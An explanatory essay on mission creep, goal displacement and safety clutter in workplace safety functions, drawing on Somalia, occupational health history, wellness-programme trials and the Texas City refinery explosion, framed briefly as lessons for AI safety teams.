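# Mission creep in safety functions and its lessons for AI safety teams

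## What is mission creep in a safety function?

Many workplace safety officers in Britain are now responsible for quality, environmental protection and security as well as preventing accidents. Spencer (2024), in *Beware moving boundaries!*, adds staff wellbeing to the list. When he entered the profession more than 30 years earlier, occupational health nurses and doctors did that work.

A safety function is the people in an organisation whose job is to prevent harm, whether they form one team or several. Factories, railways, hospitals, online platforms and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) all have them. The function's remit is the harms and tasks it is responsible for, on paper and in practice. These can differ. For example, someone whose job description is still "accident prevention" may spend half the week on environmental permits. Mission creep is the gradual growth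 or shift of a remit without a decision that weighs the loss to the original task. Some AI safety teams exist to prevent very large harms, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI systems, so it matters a good deal whether other duties draw them away from that work.

Mission creep in a safety function is the gradual addition of duties without anyone considering what the original task will lose. For example, a chemical plant might have a team of inspectors whose task is to prevent explosions. Over two years, managers ask the team to run the first-aid courses, then the recycling scheme, then a survey on stress, and nobody asks how many inspections the plant will lose. If the inspectors do lose time to the new duties, the original task is also diluted. Dilution is a loss of staff time, management attention or authority for the original task because other duties take them.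 Either can happen without the other. If the plant hires a trainer and a survey officer for the new work, the remit widens but the number of inspections stays the same. If a board knowingly adds a duty and accepts that inspections will fall by a tenth, it dilutes the original task without mission creep.

A captured safety function serves the organisation's interests, such as its image, instead of the people it exists to protect. Its list of duties may stay the same. For example, inspectors may still carry out inspections but prioritise the units a journalist could photograph from the road over those most likely to explode. This often stems from concern about secondary risk, which is the risk of blame, liability or lost reputation to those who manage the hazard.

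Dissolution means closing a safety team and moving its people or duties to other teams. The closure has a date, so it is easy to observe, but its effect on safety work is hard to judge. Sixteen inspectors spread over six production departments may carry out the same inspections as before, or they may come under pressure from new managers who have output targets to meet.

### Where the phrase comes from

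"Mission creep" began as a military term. In December 1992, President George H. W. Bush sent US troops to Somalia to protect food deliveries during a famine, with no mention of rebuilding the state. Jim Hoagland, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, used the phrase about Somalia in April 1993. Between then and October, militiamen loyal to the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aideed killed more than 20 Pakistani peacekeepers, and the intervention, by then under the United Nations, took on further aims, including arresting Aideed, disarming the factions and founding a national police force. *The New York Times* took up the phrase in October, after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in the capital, Mogadishu.

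Each step had a reason. According to the official history from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, their chairman, General Colin Powell, opposed sending special forces to hunt for Aideed until land mines killed four American soldiers and wounded four more in August. Powell then agreed, arguing that otherwise "we are going to be nibbled to death", and a task force of 440 arrived. Within two weeks Robert Gosende, the senior US diplomat in Mogadishu, wanted it to capture Aideed's lieutenants as well, and people in the field proposed using it for patrols and convoy escort. General Joseph Hoar, who commanded US forces in the region, warned Powell of a "potential for additional mission creep". Powell's deputy, Admiral David Jeremiah, asked at meeting after meeting for a definition of the final objective.

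Gosende's answer to Hoar was that the wider aims had been approved in a Security Council resolution, which the US government had reviewed in minute detail before the vote. Hoar objected to the resources those aims required. He argued that the United Nations was trying to create conditions Somalia had not known for many years, if ever, and that the United States had either to persuade it to adopt smaller aims or to commit far more of its own forces indefinitely. The same disagreement arises in safety departments, where a duty may be formally approved but have no staff to carry it out.

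### Goal displacement

Sociologists had described a related failure, called goal displacement, long before 1993. An organisation replaces the goal it was founded to serve with other goals, which can happen even when nobody adds to its duties. According to the dictionary entry *goals-displacement*, the new goals often serve employees' interests, and the process was first noticed by Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who studied the German Social Democratic Party.

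Michels published his book on socialist parties in 1911, after some years as a party member. His argument, in the extracts reprinted as Michels (1966), in *Oligarchy*, starts with size. Ten thousand members cannot deliberate in one hall, so they elect delegates. The delegates' work grows complicated, so the party hires trained people and keeps them in post for years. A party school in Berlin taught such officials. Michels counts 141 students for 1910–11, of whom 101 already held a post in the labour movement or obtained one as soon as the course ended. The party was now a source of income for its officials as well as a means to socialism. Michels reports that even the party's radicals would rather give up internal democracy than weaken the organisation, because they believed organisation was the only means to socialism and so already contained the revolution.

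The organisation can then easily come to put its own survival first. According to the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, the survival of the organisation takes precedence over the revolution, while the party adds more immediate goals, such as collective bargaining and a share in town government. The leaders need not be cynics. They respond to the demands of running a large organisation, and often fail to notice that they have confused its interests with those of the members. Critics have objected that Michels used the word "oligarchy" for many separate processes, some of which may occur without the others, and that evidence from workers' parties does not prove a law for every organisation. His account is best read as describing a pressure that some organisations resist.

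Rules can also displace the purpose they were meant to serve. The American sociologist Robert Merton describes how this happens in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An effective bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it demands strict devotion to its rules. Officials come to treat the rules as absolute and lose sight of what they were for, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". They then adapt badly to cases that the rule-makers did not foresee. The devotion that makes the bureaucracy efficient in general makes it inefficient in these cases.

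Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the country for five years without a break. The break was his trip to Antarctica with an American expedition, on a ship under the American flag. Merton thinks organisations instil more devotion to rules than they need, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. He also thinks careers built on seniority and pensions reinforce this devotion. A safety inspector who is too devoted to rules completes every form on time and never asks whether the forms prevent injuries. Such work can pile up as safety clutter, which uses time and attention without making operations safer.

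Philip Selznick, a student of Merton's, emphasised time. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise attributes to him, he argues that running an organisation creates problems that have no necessary connection to its professed goal. These problems take up more and more of people's time and thought until, judged by what people do, they have replaced the goal. This version is the easiest to use when assessing a safety team, because the assessor needs only a calendar to check it.

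Michels and Merton argued from cases they had chosen, and neither shows how often organisations lose their purpose in these ways. Goal displacement and mission creep can also occur separately. A team that keeps the same few duties for twenty years can come to treat completing its checklists as the goal. It is also possible for a team to take on a dozen duties and stay focused on preventing deaths, though Selznick's argument suggests that each new duty makes this harder because it brings its own meetings, reports and deadlines.

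### Why remits grow

According to Spencer, an employer with a new problem has three options: recruit someone, pay a consultant, or require existing staff to take on the job. Recruits and consultants cost money that a finance director can see. When the safety officer takes on the job, an inspection doesn't take place, but no budget shows this, so using the nearest team seems to cost nothing.

A new law can suddenly widen a safety function's remit by creating a duty that someone in the company has to take on. The remit can also widen slowly, as an old law comes to apply to new kinds of work. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act dates from 1974, when mining, oil extraction and manufacturing led the economy. It now applies mostly to service businesses, in circumstances that Spencer argues its originators did not envisage, and the safety profession has had to cover them too.

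Incidents expand a safety function faster. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, employers had to bring staff and customers back into buildings safely, and safety officers took on what Spencer concedes was primarily a public health matter. Some of them still support the rehabilitation of workers with long COVID, even though the emergency has ended.

Spare money can also leave a safety team with lasting duties. A manager who expects to lose any unspent budget at the end of the financial year has a reason to find a project for it, perhaps a resilience workshop, and the project will still need someone to run it after the money is gone.

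Safety staff may also welcome the extra work. Spencer, head of advice and practice at the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, the profession's own body, recommends working in the "no man's land" between disciplines, partly because the problems there are more interesting and partly because it lets safety staff show employers their added value. A wider job can also mean a higher rank. Personnel managers, risk managers and corporate responsibility staff have all moved into health and safety, particularly in larger companies, so safety staff who turn duties down may lose them to these groups.

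Spencer himself doubts that a fixed boundary is worth defending. He argues that modern business problems are complex and ambiguous and need project teams from several disciplines, so safety staff should protect their core skills and worry less about where their profession stops. This is sound advice on who should join a project, but it doesn't address workload. An engineer can remain competent to assess a pressure vessel and have no time to do it. The column, a short opinion piece, gives no figures on what safety officers stopped doing as their jobs grew.

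### Telling justified growth from creep

Some growth in a safety function's scope is justified because hazards change. A function that refused every new hazard would soon guard only against old ones. Four questions help to distinguish justified changes from mission creep.

1. Is the new harm real? Somebody should be able to name who gets hurt, how badly and roughly how often.
2. Does the team have the skill to reduce it? Knowing how to test a relief valve is no preparation for helping a colleague with depression. If the skill lies elsewhere, so should the duty.
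3. Did someone decide on the change? There should be a name and a date, and the person should have had the authority to refuse.
4. What did the team give up? "Nothing" is a believable answer if new staff came with the new duty. Otherwise it usually means that nobody looked.

The pandemic work passes the harm test and largely passes the skill test, since safety officers already knew how to control exposure to hazards at work. Employers clearly decided to reopen their buildings, but the case can't be settled without knowing whether they also decided what their safety officers would set aside. The wider aims in Somalia were deliberately chosen, but they failed the cost test.

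By this test, mission creep is a fault in how a remit changed, whether the result is good or bad. A team can drift into a duty that saves lives, for example. Even a board that answers all four questions carefully can choose wrongly, but it will at least know what it chose and be able to reverse it.

### Why share of headcount misleads

The share of staff who still work on the original task is a simple but flawed measure of what a team gave up. In an invented example, a company has a safety team of 20, of whom 16 work on severe hazards, and the team's leader meets the chief executive eight times a quarter to discuss those hazards. The table compares three possible changes with that starting point.

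| | Staff | On severe hazards | Share | Meetings a quarter on severe hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 16 | 80% | 8 |
| Team grows along with its remit | 50 | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| New duties, no new staff | 20 | 8 | 40% | 8 |
| Same staff, less access | 20 | 16 | 80% | 2 |

In the team that grows to 50, the effort spent on severe hazards rises by a quarter, from 16 people to 20, even though its share of the team halves. A critic could truthfully report that the company had halved the proportion of its safety staff working on severe hazards, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the effort had fallen. In the team that takes on new duties with no new staff, the share also falls to 40%, but the effort halves.

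If staffing stays the same, headcount figures will not show that the leader now has two meetings instead of eight in which to ask the chief executive for money or a shutdown. If new duties fill the other six meetings, this is dilution of management attention. If the chief executive has lost interest, the team has grown weaker for a different reason, and shedding duties will not help.

Even the larger team may be less able to handle severe hazards than its 20 people working on them suggest. If its leader divides a 40-hour week in proportion to staff, the time for severe hazards drops from 32 hours to 16. Or if the company grew from ten plants to twenty in the same period, the number of people on severe hazards fell from 1.6 per plant to one. Share of headcount alone is therefore a poor measure of dilution. A better measure is the number of people on severe hazards relative to the size of those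 hazards, together with how often the team's leader reaches someone with the power to stop an operation.

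## How did occupational health and safety come to take in wellbeing?

Britain regulated factory hours before factory machines. The Factory Act of 1833 limited how long children could work in textile mills and gave four inspectors the job of enforcing the limits. Parliament first required mill owners to fence dangerous machinery in 1844. Safety staff later dealt mostly with machines, falls and chemicals. More recently, they have begun to address long hours again, as one of several psychosocial hazards. These are features of work, such as excessive workload or bullying, that can damage mental or physical health.

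### From machines to stress

The Italian physician Bernardino Ramazzini described the health hazards of more than fifty occupations in 1700, as Michell (2025) recounts in *Occupational health and workplace wellbeing*. Only in 1895 did British law require doctors to report cases of lead, phosphorus and arsenic poisoning to the factory inspectorate, which appointed its first medical inspector, Thomas Legge, in 1898. An inspector can see that a machine has no guard, but lead poisoning may take months to show and asbestos cancers take decades. Protecting workers from disease therefore required people who could measure dust and fumes and follow workers' health over time.

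Until the 1970s Britain had separate safety laws for different trades. A committee under Lord Robens recommended one general law in 1972, and the Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. The Act requires employers to protect the "health, safety and welfare at work" of their staff as far as is reasonably practicable, and its definition of personal injury includes damage to a person's mental condition. The US Congress had similarly included mental health in 1970, when it founded the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency, and told it to study psychological factors too. In 1983 NIOSH put psychological disorders on its list of the ten leading work-related diseases and injuries.

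A court case showed British employers that stress could cost them money. John Walker managed social workers for Northumberland County Council and had a breakdown in 1986 under a growing caseload. He returned to the same job with little extra help and had a second breakdown in 1987. In 1994 the High Court held the council liable for the second breakdown, because after the first it could have foreseen the harm. In 2004 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, published standards on six sources of stress: demands, control, support, relationships, role and change.

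Paul Schulte and Steven Sauter, who both worked for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), divide the field's history into five eras in the CDC's *Work and Well-being*: founding ideas, child labour, toxic agents, stress and wellbeing. The eras overlap because old hazards remain when new ones arrive. For example, the share of long-serving US coal miners with black lung, a disease caused by breathing dust, fell from 30% to about 5% by the late 1990s, after Congress limited dust in 1969. But *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report by mine safety campaigners, cites NIOSH researchers who reported in August 2026 that 32.5% of long-serving miners in Central Appalachia now have the disease.

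### Total Worker Health and the case for a wider field

NIOSH launched its Total Worker Health programme in 2011. The field had traditionally aimed for workers to go home as healthy as they arrived, and the new goal was for them to go home healthier. The programme combines protection from hazards with efforts to improve workers' general health, and funds ten university research centres. One of them, at Harvard, studies pay, benefits and work schedules as well as physical demands.

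Schulte, Delclos and colleagues (2019) argue openly for a wider remit in *Toward an Expanded Focus for Occupational Safety and Health*. They begin with changes in employment. A worker on short contracts may face different hazards in March and June, with a spell of unemployment in between, and no single employer is responsible for the combined risk. They add that hazards at work combine with other risks, such as smoking, age and chronic disease. For instance, a smoker who breathes asbestos runs a far higher risk of lung cancer than a non-smoker with the same exposure, so a safety officer who ignores smoking will misjudge the smoker's risk.

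The skills they want include economics, anthropology, gerontology, climate science, architecture and urban planning. They leave open whether safety professionals should master these subjects or learn when to consult specialists. The difference matters for workload, since mastering a subject like gerontology takes years, far longer than consulting a gerontologist. Schulte and Sauter would go further and have the field treat unemployment itself as a hazard to workers, though a factory's safety officer could probably do little about it.

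Some safety staff in Britain already monitor workers' health as well as controlling hazards, and Spencer thinks it may be "counterproductive" to argue over the profession's boundaries there. But he also advises the profession to protect its core skills, which fits better with calling in specialists than with trying to replace them.

A wider remit would also need more staff and money. Schulte and colleagues concede that the field has "not nearly enough" resources for its existing problems. They answer that a fuller account of the harm might attract more money, a point Schulte and Felknor (2020) repeat in *An Expanded Focus for Occupational Safety and Health*. They also propose marketing the field, because governments, companies and universities were cutting it and students did not find it relevant. These worries are understandable, but they concern the profession's survival, as in Michels's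 account of the German socialists. They would count in favour of a wider remit even if it prevented no harm.

### NIOSH after the 2025 cuts

On 1 April 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to 90% of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 staff, according to *HHS Reverses NIOSH Staffing Cuts* (2026) from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists. The department brought back 328 people that spring, including some who approve respirators or monitor coal miners' lungs, and revoked all the notices in January 2026. By then many people had left, at least 20% of the staff according to AIHA's *Preserve NIOSH* (2026).

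Congress gave NIOSH $366.8 million for 2026, about 1% more than the year before. That included $11.8 million for Total Worker Health, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* This is about 3% of the budget. Other research lines may pay for some wellbeing work too, but closing the programme would free little money for research on dust, falls or machinery.

The White House wants much deeper cuts in 2027. It asked for $92.2 million for NIOSH, while a House committee approved $311.2 million (Safety+Health, *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*). The health department would merge what remained of NIOSH into a new National Center for Chemicals and Toxins, which would keep respirator approval, mining research and a register of firefighters' cancers (Safety+Health, *Department of Health and Human Services proposes trimming NIOSH programs*).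 The plan would end three research and training budget lines worth about $268 million a year. These also fund research on injuries and toxic exposures, so the plan would not return the agency to its older duties.

Meanwhile NIOSH is planning for the programme to continue. In July 2026 it forecast $58.5 million for a new round of ten Total Worker Health centres, starting in September 2027, in CDC's *NIOSH Centers of Excellence for Total Worker Health*. *NIOSH Awards $8.5 Million for Occupational Safety and Health Training*, in Occupational Health & Safety, reports that in September it also funded a training centre in the Mountain and Plains region until 2031. But the department's 2027 plan would abolish the budget line for such centres. The forecast does not guarantee funding, and Total Worker Health now depends on whether Congress keeps overruling the White House.

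### From guidance to legal duties

In June 2021 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 45003, the first international standard on psychosocial hazards. It accompanies ISO 45001, the general standard for managing workplace safety, and applies the same method of finding hazards, assessing and controlling the risk, and checking the result. ISO 45003 groups the hazards under how employers organise work, how people at work treat each other, and the workplace and its equipment. The standard is guidance and has no legal force of its own.

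Some governments have gone further. Sweden issued binding rules on workload, working hours and victimisation in 2015. Australia's model safety law of 2011, which most of its states adopted, defined health as both physical and psychological. In 2022 the national policy body, Safe Work Australia, added model regulations requiring employers to manage psychosocial risks, and New South Wales and Queensland were among the first states to bring such rules into force. Victoria, which has its own safety law, followed on 1 December 2025. Employers there may rely on training and information alone to manage these risks only if nothing more effective is reasonably practicable, and if they combine training with other measures, training must not be the main one.

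Victoria's rule matters because employers often do the reverse.

### Changing the job or coaching the worker

Michell, who works at the same professional body as Spencer, separates three terms that safety staff often mix up. An occupational disease is a specific condition caused by a specific exposure, such as asbestosis. Work-related ill health is wider and includes conditions that work makes worse, such as childhood asthma that flares up around irritants and improves at weekends. Workplace wellbeing covers a person's general health and experience of work, and isn't tied to any exposure. Measures to improve it might include healthier canteen food or a mindfulness course, and a human resources department can run them.

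Workplace wellbeing programmes began separately from accident prevention. Employee assistance programmes started in the 1950s, mainly for alcoholism and mental health problems. Wellness programmes took shape in the mid-1970s, largely because American employers were paying more of their workers' medical bills and wanted to pay less. Johnson & Johnson's "Live for Life", launched in 1979, covered smoking, weight, nutrition, exercise and stress management.

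The two traditions overlap on stress, where the word "wellbeing" covers two quite different responses. Suppose a hospital ward has two nurses at night and needs three. The hospital can hire another nurse or give the two nurses a meditation app. Only hiring changes the hazard, but the hospital's annual report could list either under wellbeing.

In the British Safety Council's *Psychosocial risks at work*, Manal Azzi, who leads work on safety policy at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, argues that employers should set clear roles, provide enough staff and other resources, and give people more say over their tasks. The ILO also suggests rotating people out of demanding duties and giving them time to recover. Azzi thinks assistance programmes and stress training may provide support but leave the causes in place. Natalie Schwatka, a Colorado researcher with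 a NIOSH grant on safety and mental health in industries such as construction and mining, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that many companies connect people to treatment but few try to prevent mental illness.

Schulte and colleagues warn that their own proposal could lead employers to promote fitness and coping instead of giving workers more control over their jobs, to select healthy workers instead of protecting all of them, and to blame workers who fall ill. A wellbeing app also appeals to managers because it doesn't require them to change the night shift.

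### Trials of individual programmes

Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif ran the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study at the University of Illinois and published the main results in 2019. They enrolled 4,834 employees and randomly assigned 3,300 of them to a programme of health screening, a health questionnaire and wellness activities, with cash rewards for taking part. The other 1,534 could not join. After more than two years, the programme had increased the number of employees who went for screening, but the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, productivity, self-reported health or most health behaviours.

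They also showed why earlier studies had looked so promising. In the year before the programme began, the employees who would later take part already had lower medical bills and healthier habits than those who would not. Anyone who compared the two groups would have credited the programme with this existing difference. The randomised comparison was precise enough to rule out 84% of earlier estimates of the programme's effect on medical spending and absence.

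Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker randomised whole workplaces instead of individuals. Their trial, also published in 2019, covered 32,974 employees at 160 sites of BJ's Wholesale Club, a US warehouse retailer. Over 18 months, 20 sites received eight modules on subjects such as nutrition, exercise and stress, and the other 140 did not. Employees at the programme sites more often reported exercising regularly (69.8% against 61.9%) and actively managing their weight (69.2% against 54.7%). But their blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, medical spending, absence and job performance were no better. Results at about three years were similar.

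Both trials tested general health programmes, while William Fleming of Oxford studied resilience training, mindfulness, wellbeing apps and coaching, using survey answers from 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations. In the version he published in 2024, participants were no better off than non-participants on several measures of wellbeing. Volunteering was the main exception. Stressed workers may be more likely to sign up for resilience training, which would hide a benefit. Fleming examined this and did not think it explained his results, but a survey at one point in time cannot rule it out.

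Older evidence is more favourable to some psychological programmes. Katherine Richardson and Hannah Rothstein combined 36 experiments on stress management in 2008 and found a medium-sized average benefit, with the largest effects from cognitive-behavioural training. The experiments covered 55 programmes, which averaged about 50 participants each, and the benefits appeared mainly in psychological measures. A well-designed course may therefore help people feel less strained. Treating someone who is already ill is also different from offering a wellness programme to everyone. But the large trials still give an employer little reason to expect that a general programme will make its workforce healthier.

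### How the ILO reached 840,000 deaths

The case for changing working conditions rests on evidence that bad conditions cause serious illness. In April 2026 the ILO estimated that psychosocial hazards at work contribute to about 840,000 deaths a year worldwide. It based this estimate on how common five hazards are among the world's workers, as Global Issues explained in *Long hours, stress and harassment are causing hundreds of thousands of early deaths* (2026). The five are job strain (high demands with little control), high effort for low reward, job insecurity, long working hours and bullying. The estimate is not a count of individual deaths, and death certificates don't list job strain as a cause.

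It then took the added risk of heart disease, stroke and mental disorders, including suicide, from studies comparing exposed workers with others. Finally, it applied those risks to global death statistics, largely from the World Health Organization (WHO), to work out what share of the deaths the hazards account for.

The standard formula for this share is p(r − 1) ÷ (1 + p(r − 1)), where p is the proportion of people exposed and r is their risk relative to everyone else's. In a hypothetical country, 10,000 workers a year die of heart disease, 20% of workers have job strain, and job strain raises the risk of such a death by 25%. The share is 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or 4.8%, which is about 476 deaths a year. If the true increase in risk were 10%, it would be about 196 deaths.

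As the example shows, the total depends heavily on a number that researchers cannot measure by experiment, because they cannot randomly assign people to twenty years of insecure work. Poorer workers are more likely both to have insecure jobs and to smoke, so if researchers adjust badly for smoking, they will attribute some of the smoking deaths to the job. People with job strain also often work long hours, so adding up the separate effects of these hazards without correcting for the overlap would count some deaths twice. The estimate could also be too low, because it covers only five hazards and a few kinds of illness.

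In an earlier estimate, from 2021, the WHO and the ILO attributed 745,000 deaths in 2016 to working 55 hours or more a week. People who worked those hours had an estimated 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who worked 35 to 40 hours. The two totals use different data, so one should not be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that long hours, the subject of the 1833 Act, could account for much of the newer figure. Even if the true number were a third of 840,000, the harm would be very large.

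### Which part of the growth is justified?

Harmful working conditions pass the first of the four questions for telling justified growth from creep, because we can name who gets hurt and how. They also pass the question of whether someone decided to include them, because legislators and regulators chose to do so in public and on known dates. In Britain, the legal basis goes back to 1974.

Critics question most strongly whether safety professionals have the skills to work on wellbeing. In 2023 eight British safety organisations formed an alliance and chose mental health as a subject to work on. In *Wellbeing*, Cooper (2023) objects that they should have chosen deaths, serious injuries and industrial disease. He argues that safety professionals generally lack the competence to deal with mental health and that wellbeing has no agreed definition. He concludes that programmes for individuals make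 no difference and that the profession can best improve wellbeing by preventing injuries.

Cooper overstates some of this evidence. He attributes the finding on individual programmes to "various meta-analyses", but the source he cites is an early version of Fleming's survey. His main evidence that better wellbeing does not reduce accidents is that a Finnish programme missed its target of 25% fewer accidents by 2020, which could have happened for many reasons. He also accepts that the evidence for changing working-time arrangements is strong, but sets it aside because safety staff do not control working hours.

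But safety staff rarely control the speed of a production line either. They assess the danger, propose a change and take it to someone who can order it. They can do the same with a rota that leaves drivers five hours to sleep. Judging whether a driver is depressed takes a specialist, and Cooper is right that safety staff should not attempt it. Hours, staffing and shift patterns therefore pass the test of skill fairly easily. Bullying passes if someone trained in investigating it takes the cases, but looking after individual workers' mental health does not.

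General wellness programmes do worse. Poor diet and lack of exercise cause harm, but the trials show little evidence that these programmes reduce it, and running them requires no knowledge of hazards. If an employer wants to offer yoga because staff enjoy it, human resources can arrange the classes. The broadest idea of wellbeing, covering a worker's whole quality of life, fails even earlier because it doesn't identify a particular harm to prevent.

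Even the justified duties may have led the safety team to give up other work. Michell warns that neglecting dust, chemicals and noise could bring back diseases that people thought were under control. Black lung did come back, but its rise began in the early 2000s, before Total Worker Health existed, and Perkins and colleagues link it mainly to silica dust from cutting through more rock. This shows that an old hazard can return, but not that wellbeing work allows it to. We would need other evidence to tell whether added tasks draw effort away from preventing deaths.

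The burden on a single company is easier to foresee. A regulator can require an employer to control excessive workload without requiring it to hire anyone to do so. If the employer gives the job to a safety officer who already has a full week, the officer's workload becomes a psychosocial hazard too.

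## Does added safety work draw effort away from preventing deaths and disasters?

In *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) quote an employee of an Australian building contractor who spends perhaps 70% of some weeks on administration and only 30% on site. Another contractor had to pull four safety staff off a site to deal with paperwork. Whether this leads to more deaths depends on what the paperwork achieves and on what these people would otherwise have done.

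### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish two things that companies often treat as the same. Safety work is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as a risk assessment or an audit. The safety of work is the prevention of injury.

*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, lists four things that decide whether a job is safe: the surroundings and equipment, the people nearby, the way workers do the task, and their tools. In a typical accident, someone works alone in a dangerous place without the right tool, improvises and gets hurt.

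Most safety work affects deaths and disasters only indirectly. A safety induction, for example, can prevent an accident only if it changes what a new worker knows and, as a result, what the worker does on site. Such work fails if any step fails, as when nobody reads the written method for a job.

Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds:

- Social safety work shows people inside the company that they and their colleagues care about safety. Many companies open meetings with a "safety moment", in which someone tells a short story about an accident or a hazard.
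- Demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the company is safe. Workers may pause before a task to think about its hazards, a check known in Australia as a Take 5, and then fill in a card so that the company can prove they did it.
- Administrative safety work keeps the management system running. Staff update procedures and compile injury statistics.
- Physical safety work changes the workplace, for instance by fitting a guard to a saw.

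One activity can be of several kinds. The pause in a Take 5 may prevent an injury, while the card mainly serves an auditor.

Rae and Provan see some value in the first three kinds. A company that did none of them could not convince regulators and clients that it was doing enough, and would soon have to stop operating. But injury prevention is very hard to measure, so companies rely on evidence of safety work instead. For example, a company can show an inspector 400 completed cards far more easily than it can show that the cards prevented any falls.

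*Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, objects that safety is really about helping people tackle risk, which none of the four kinds of safety work describes. A foreman's chat with a roofer about the wind does fit the four kinds awkwardly. But we can still judge the chat as we would an induction, by whether it changes what the roofer does.

### What safety professionals do with their time

Rae and Provan's theory does not specify how much of each kind of safety work staff do. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied this in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals about their tasks every month for six months, and a researcher spent more than 240 hours observing safety staff at work. They then sorted the tasks into the four kinds.

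The safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work. The researchers report "an absence of safety professional work directed at reducing safety risks to workers". Participants often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and their advice came second to line managers' objectives.

Provan and Woods (2019) suggest in *Caught in the middle* that this happens because managers want predictability, control, good news and measurable improvement from safety staff, while workers have to keep adapting to conditions that nobody predicted. A clean audit suits managers better than a site visit that finds a crew improvising with the wrong ladder, because the visit brings bad news and an expense.

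The ethnography covered only 12 people, and the researchers sorted the tasks using categories from their own theory. Engineers and maintenance crews may have been making the workplace safer while the safety staff wrote reports. The study does not show that the safety staff had once done more to reduce risks directly, so we can't tell whether their effort was diluted.

### How safety clutter builds up

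Rae, Provan and two co-authors introduced the idea of safety clutter in 2018 and identified three ways it forms. *Safety clutter*, a June 2026 study by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises these three ways.

Duplication means doing the same job several times. A supervisor told Raheemy and colleagues about a crew that heard about the dangers of heat in three meetings in one day, all for the same task. Generalisation means applying a rule where it makes little sense, as when office staff have to follow procedures written for dangerous field work. Over-specification means writing more detail than anyone can use. Provan once found a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

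Clutter also accumulates because managers find it easier to add tasks than to remove them. An accident creates pressure to add a check, but few events prompt anyone to review existing checks. In *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, published by the safety software company myosh, a researcher reports that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding an activity.

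Removing a task can be risky for the person who removes it. If a manager abolishes a form and someone dies a month later, investigators will ask about the form, whereas nobody is likely to blame a death on a useless form that a manager added. A regulator told Lim and colleagues that companies keep old procedures because they fear being held to account if they change one and an accident follows. This concern about secondary risk can keep a form in use long after it has stopped protecting anyone.

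A consultant told Lim and colleagues that a method statement starts short, grows after each accident or near miss, and reaches 20, 30 or 50 pages after a few years. "By trying to cover everything, we cover nothing," the consultant said. An employers' representative said that nobody read method statements that had grown to 60 to 90 pages. In response, companies gave workers a short hazard card covering the same risks, but kept the long document.

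Clients and auditors also create safety work. One contractor counted nine audits in 20 days. Another had four or five external auditors in one year, and they disagreed about what its safety system should contain, so staff kept rewriting it.

### Clutter on building sites

Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Australian construction: nine from contractors, three from unions, two from clients, two from regulators, one from an employers' association and one consultant. They found nine features of clutter, which they grouped into three categories. Misintended practices add nothing to safety and exist to tick a box or show compliance. Excessive practices may have some value, but they are too long or repetitive, or go further than safety requires in order to satisfy outsiders. Irrelevant practices don't match the job. For instance, one company could track its vehicles in real time but still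 made drivers fill in a journey form.

Raheemy and colleagues held three focus-group sessions of about seven hours each with a panel of 29 construction safety experts. A researcher then shadowed crews at 11 construction sites for about 200 hours, talking to 26 people as they worked. From the sessions and site visits, the team identified 11 types of clutter in four families.

| Family | Types | Example |
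|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Overcomplicated, overdone, repetitive | An online hazard analysis takes 45 minutes and includes many steps that do not apply to the job |
| Irrelevant | Misguided, misplaced, dead-end | A manager receives a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read |
| Inaccessible | Unreachable, noisy, buried | Staff store lessons from past accidents in files that are very hard to search |
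| Invalid | Incorrect, obsolete | New workers receive training on tasks that are no longer part of the job |

The researchers call the first three families conditional clutter, because a better design could make the activity useful. They call the invalid family pure clutter, because it rests on a false assumption or on conditions that no longer exist. The labels apply to parts of an activity, so a briefing before a dangerous lift may be essential even if half of it repeats yesterday's briefing.

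One worker spends more than an hour and a half every morning filling in four safety forms. Over a five-day week, that adds up to at least seven and a half hours, or nearly a full working day.

Both studies record which tasks people consider useless, but they didn't measure whether those tasks prevent injuries and can't show how common clutter is across the industry. They are also not fully independent, since Helen Lingard worked on both. Building contractors, who have a commercial interest in less paperwork, helped to fund the Australian study. But the union representatives also complained about the paperwork, and they have little reason to want employers to do less for safety.

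### Texas City and the wrong measure

A safety department can also neglect deadly hazards by tracking the wrong metric. Oil refineries have to manage two kinds of safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, which are much rarer but can kill many people at once.

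On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that makes components for petrol and overfilled one of its towers. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower at 1:04 p.m., but the actual level was 158 feet. Safety valves then opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. It exploded at 1:20 p.m., killing 15 people and injuring another 180. Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

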